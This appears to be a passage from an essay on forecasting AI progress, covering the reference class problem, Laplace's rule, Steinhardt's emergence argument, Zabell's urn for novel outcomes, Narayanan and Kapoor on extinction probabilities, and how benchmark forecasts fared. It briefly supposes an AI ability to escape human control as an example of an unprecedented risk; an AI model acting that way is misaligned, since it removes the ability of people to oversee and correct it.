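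In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, Alexander Tolbert and a coauthor argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone predicts many individual cases together, although they cannot settle the right probability for one case alone. Suppose that jumps occur on 20% of multiple-choice tests and 60% of mathematics tests, and the next test is a multiple-choice test in mathematics. A forecaster with results from 200 earlier multiple-choice mathematics tests can count the jumps among them. If the next test is the first of its kind, the two frequencies conflict and the data cannot show which is better. There are enough benchmarks from one generation of models to the next for some comparisons of this sort, but a test for a newly suspected danger may not closely resemble any earlier test.

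### When the process changes

Even when forecasters agree on a reference class, past cases may be poor evidence about the next one. Laplace's rule assumes exchangeability, so it gives the same forecast whatever the order of the cases. Suppose testers found an unexpected ability in four of eight successive models. The rule gives a 5/10, or 50%, chance of another such surprise in the ninth model, whether the surprises came in models 1, 3, 6 and 8 or in models 5 through 8. Most people who saw the second history would expect a fifth surprise.

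A forecaster would have some reason to treat the order of the surprises as informative. If order carried no information, all 70 ways of placing four surprises among eight models would be equally likely, so the chance that the last four models produced all of them would be 1 in 70. The forecaster might then discard the first four models and apply Laplace's rule to the rest, which gives a 5/6 (83%) chance that the next model will also produce a surprise. This correction is risky too, because a forecaster who looks for a pattern after seeing the data can usually find one.

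Checking the order of the data can reveal only changes that have already affected it. A new training method may change the process in the very model the forecaster wants to predict. For example, AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber ability when two new models exceeded the revised trend.

Another remedy is to count something that changes less over time. *Multitudinous outside views* gives the example of a Tesla share, which cost $1,800 when the piece appeared but had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year. A count of past prices would therefore have made even the current price look almost impossible. The piece suggests modelling the price as a random walk, in which each movement starts from the latest price, and using past cases to estimate how large the movements are.

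For AI models, the equivalent is to count forecast errors instead of scores. Suppose a forecaster has used the same rule for ten models and recorded how far each did better or worse than expected. If the errors are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. The chance that the eleventh model will beat its forecast by more than any previous model did is therefore 1/11, or about 9%. This calculation does not require the errors to follow a bell curve, but it puts no limit on how large such an error could be. It also fails if the errors are growing.

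### Steinhardt's count of broken trends

Jacob Steinhardt argues in *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of blog posts, that trends in AI are breaking more often. Engineers forecast by extending trends, he writes, but one of those trends is that new kinds of behaviour emerge more and more frequently. Anyone who extends that trend should expect others to break, so pure extrapolation undermines itself.

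He cites four cases as evidence. Cheaper storage made it practical for machines to learn from data, a change he dates to about 1995. Faster hardware made deep neural networks practical around 2015. In 2020, GPT-3 could learn tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and in 2021 researchers discovered grokking.

The argument against extrapolation therefore also relies on a count, of only four dates. The gaps between them are 20, 5 and 1 years. If such breaks happened independently at a constant average rate, there would be a one-in-six chance that each gap was shorter than the one before, and a less than 1% chance that the gaps shrank by factors of at least 4 and then 5. Taken at face value, the dates are fairly strong evidence that such breaks are becoming more frequent.

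However, that calculation assumes that the list includes every comparable break. Steinhardt concedes that his selection is probably biased, possibly toward recent events. A writer in 2022 would more easily remember a striking result from 2021 than one from 2003, and this alone could make the gaps on his list shrink. The cases also differ in kind, since two are changes in how a whole field worked and two are behaviours of particular networks. Steinhardt expects a carefully compiled list to show the same pattern, and he offered to bet on further breaks.

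Steinhardt has only four cases from AI, so he supports them with a prior, an estimate of how common emergence is before one looks at AI. He finds emergence throughout physics, biology, economics and computer science. He considers biology the closest comparison, because evolution and neural network training both build complicated systems out of simple parts. For instance, long DNA molecules can store a genome, while small molecules have too few possible states. Even a fruit fly's eye, which can barely detect objects, needs 16,000 cells. He says these comparisons changed his mind about as much as the four AI cases did.

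Examples of things that changed qualitatively as they grew make emergence in AI more plausible, but they do not provide a frequency, because they leave out everything that grew without changing in this way. AI Impacts, by contrast, also recorded the trends in which it found no discontinuity, so it could calculate the share of trends that had one. Steinhardt's definition of emergence also includes gradual changes, some of which a forecaster could have predicted by extending a curve.

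If he is right, the problem is worse for forecasters who extend curves than for those who count how often such curves fail. But a rising failure rate would violate exchangeability, and a simple count over the whole record would underestimate the chance that the next trend will break.

Steinhardt thinks forecasting is still possible. In another part of the series, he argues that experimental findings generalise surprisingly far, so well-chosen experiments on today's systems can reveal much about later ones. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a 2021 essay, he expects new behaviours to emerge routinely but calls the future "not unknowable". From past examples, he estimates that a new capability takes six months to five years to go from its first signs to widespread use. A forecast based only on those first signs could therefore still leave time to prepare, although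 six months is short for a government.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

A more basic objection is that a frequency makes no sense unless someone can say in advance what might happen. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make this argument about biological evolution in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. A bettor can calculate the odds on a die because its six faces are the only possible outcomes. In evolution, they argue, nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance.

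Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish float at a constant depth. It evolved from the lungs of earlier fish after water got into some of those lungs. The swim bladder then made it possible for a worm or a bacterium to evolve to live only inside it. Longo and colleagues argue that the possible uses of a body part are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no procedure could list them all. Without a list, there is no space of possibilities over which to define probabilities.

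The objection applies when the kinds of relevant variables are unknown. Longo and colleagues accept that physicists can calculate with an unknown number of particles, because each extra particle is of a known type.

They do not discuss neural networks, but the comparison is easy to make. If a model chooses from 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens. That set is enormous but well defined. There is no comparable definition of the uses people may find for those texts, as the players of AI Dungeon showed.

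Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, shows how to assign a probability to something new without listing what it might be. He starts from a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, and explains it with an urn that starts with only a black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back along with another ball, which is a new colour if the drawn ball was black and the same colour as the drawn ball otherwise. Each colour represents a kind of observation, such as a species, and drawing the black ball represents finding a new kind.

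Suppose that the black ball is θ times as likely to come up as any single coloured ball. After N draws the urn contains N coloured balls, so

chance of a new kind = θ / (N + θ)

chance of a kind already seen n times = n / (N + θ)

De Morgan's original rule sets θ to 1. Zabell derives this rule, which might otherwise look arbitrary, from a weaker form of exchangeability. An explorer who has never heard of pandas cannot assign a probability to seeing a panda, then a crow, then a panda, but she can assign one to the pattern in which the first and third animals are alike and the second is different. Zabell assumes that two such patterns are equally likely if they contain groups of the same sizes. He also needs a starting belief about how common the most common kind is, how common the next one is, and so on. The rule follows from the standard belief for someone who has no particular information,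 and the explorer never needs the names of the species.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of θ. The invented log of model behaviour in the previous section had 200 observations of 57 kinds, and the Good–Turing estimate gave a 15% chance that the next observation would be of a new kind. With θ = 1, De Morgan's rule gives only 0.5%. But θ = 1 also implies about six kinds in 200 observations, far fewer than 57. A θ of about 26 matches the number found and gives a chance of 12%, close to the Good–Turing estimate.

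Zabell's result partly answers the objection, because it gives a probability that something new will appear even if no one can describe it in advance. A forecaster can also sort unknown kinds into broad categories. Suppose that two of the 57 known kinds of behaviour were harmful. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 3/59, or 5%, that another kind will be harmful. Multiplying this by the 12% chance that the next observation is of a new kind gives about 0.6% for its being both new and harmful. This assumes that undiscovered kinds are harmful as often as known ones, which is doubtful if testers look for dangers first. The forecaster still cannot assign a probability to a particular ability that nobody has thought of.

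Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) considers a person who is unaware of the objects she is about to sample. She can hold beliefs about whether the next object will be new, even though she cannot hold beliefs about any of them individually. Schipper works out which patterns of choice reveal such beliefs.

None of this solves the problem that the process can change. In Zabell's urn, the chance of a new kind falls as observations accumulate. With θ at 26, it would drop from 12% after 200 observations to about 1.3% after 2,000. This decline is reasonable when testers keep using one model in the same way. But a more capable model corresponds to a different urn, and the mathematics doesn't determine how its θ is related to the old one.

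### Whether AI risk has a usable reference class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the reference-class problem to forecasts that AI will cause human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay on the blog AI as Normal Technology. They recognise three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic: count past cases, deduce the answer from a trusted theory, or give a personal judgement backed by a good record. They argue that all three fail for extinction forecasts.

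Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past frequencies predict some events more reliably than others. Past tosses are a very reliable guide to a coin. Estimates of the risk of a car accident might differ by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events such as a country leaving the eurozone are harder to match to a reference class of similar past events, and extinction from AI is much harder still. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

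One argument against frequency-based forecasts for AI is that there is no theory comparable to the physics that connects small asteroid impacts to large ones. That physics lets astronomers extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency in thousands of observed small impacts, even though no one has observed an impact large enough to end civilisation.

That leaves forecasters' judgements, which vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in earlier tournaments) gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

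A good record on everyday questions also would not show who was right about a very rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. The number is so large partly because the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, a rough calculation gives about 100,000, which is still far too many for events that take decades to resolve.

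A reader of the blog, then called AI Snake Oil, answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or harmful either. Others defend such probabilities because they are more precise than words like "unlikely" and make forecasters accountable for what they predict. Narayanan and Kapoor object when governments impose burdens on people based on probabilities that the governments cannot justify, but they say the same forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

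The objection that forecasts lack a reference class is weaker against forecasts of capabilities than against forecasts of extinction. Its proponents acknowledge that this lack is a matter of degree. Researchers have tested many models on dozens of tasks, abrupt improvements are common enough to count, and the next result usually arrives within months. A forecaster who wrongly expects smooth progress on every benchmark will soon score worse for accuracy. The objection is stronger for an ability unlike any before it, such as one that let a model escape human control.

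Narayanan and Kapoor also say that no model can be used to estimate its own chance of being wrong. A count of past failures can provide a rough estimate. Snell and colleagues gave 90% intervals for take-off on four benchmarks, and the true value fell outside two of them. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next such interval will miss is 3/6, or 50%, instead of the 10% implied by a 90% interval. With only four cases this estimate is very imprecise, but it is better evidence of the method's reliability than the stated 90%.

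### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Steinhardt tested his view of forecasting by commissioning forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. He describes this in *AI forecasting two years in*, on his blog Bounded Regret. The two most notable benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. In the first year, progress was much faster than the forecasters expected. The best MMLU score was 68%, compared with their prediction of 57%. The best MATH score was 50.3%, also far out in the tail of their forecast.

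Some of the error came from the contest's software, which limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, according to a participant's comment on *AI forecasting one year in*. He thought that without the limit, his range for MMLU might have included the result, but his range for MATH very probably would not have. Another commenter recalled that the only results on MATH at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without chain-of-thought prompting or taking the most common of many answers. Forecasters therefore had almost no past cases on that benchmark, and the ones they had lacked variables that later mattered.

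The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the actual results on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | AI experts and other specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
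| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters, the group most closely associated with starting from past frequencies, did worse at forecasting all three scores. This is some evidence against applying cautious general forecasting habits to AI, but it is weaker than three independent failures would be, because the same advances in language models raised all three scores.

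Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median survey forecasts with the best results at the end of the year. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench was also about right. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

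Underestimates continued into 2026. A Planned Obsolescence author made predictions for the year in mid-January, and by early March the forecast for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too low (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, but the case was ambiguous on closer examination. Some forecasts have been too high, including the one by Pimpale and colleagues for SWE-bench Verified.

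These results are better evidence about the people forecasting than about the method of counting past cases. The contests and surveys let participants use any method, and a single answer could combine a trend, a reading of recent papers and a guess. Pimpale and colleagues applied a fixed rule, but it extended a curve and did not count cases.

One could treat the record itself as a reference class. The figures above show the size of the error, or the probability given to the result, for eight benchmark forecasts from the contest, the tournament and the survey. Seven were too low and one, for FrontierMath, was about right. Laplace's rule then gives an 80% chance that the next will be too low. But MATH and MMLU each appear twice, so there are fewer than eight independent cases. Forecasters also read about their past mistakes and adjust, which may be one reason the 2025 survey did better. After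 they adjust, their earlier errors are no longer exchangeable with the next one.

A direct test of counting would fix the reference class and the rule before any results came in. For example, the count of 46 benchmark tasks gives a 60% chance that the next task will improve irregularly, so it predicts about 30 irregular tasks among 50 new ones. Even allowing for chance and the small original sample, fewer than about 20 irregular tasks or more than about 40 would be strong evidence that the old tasks were a poor guide to the new ones.
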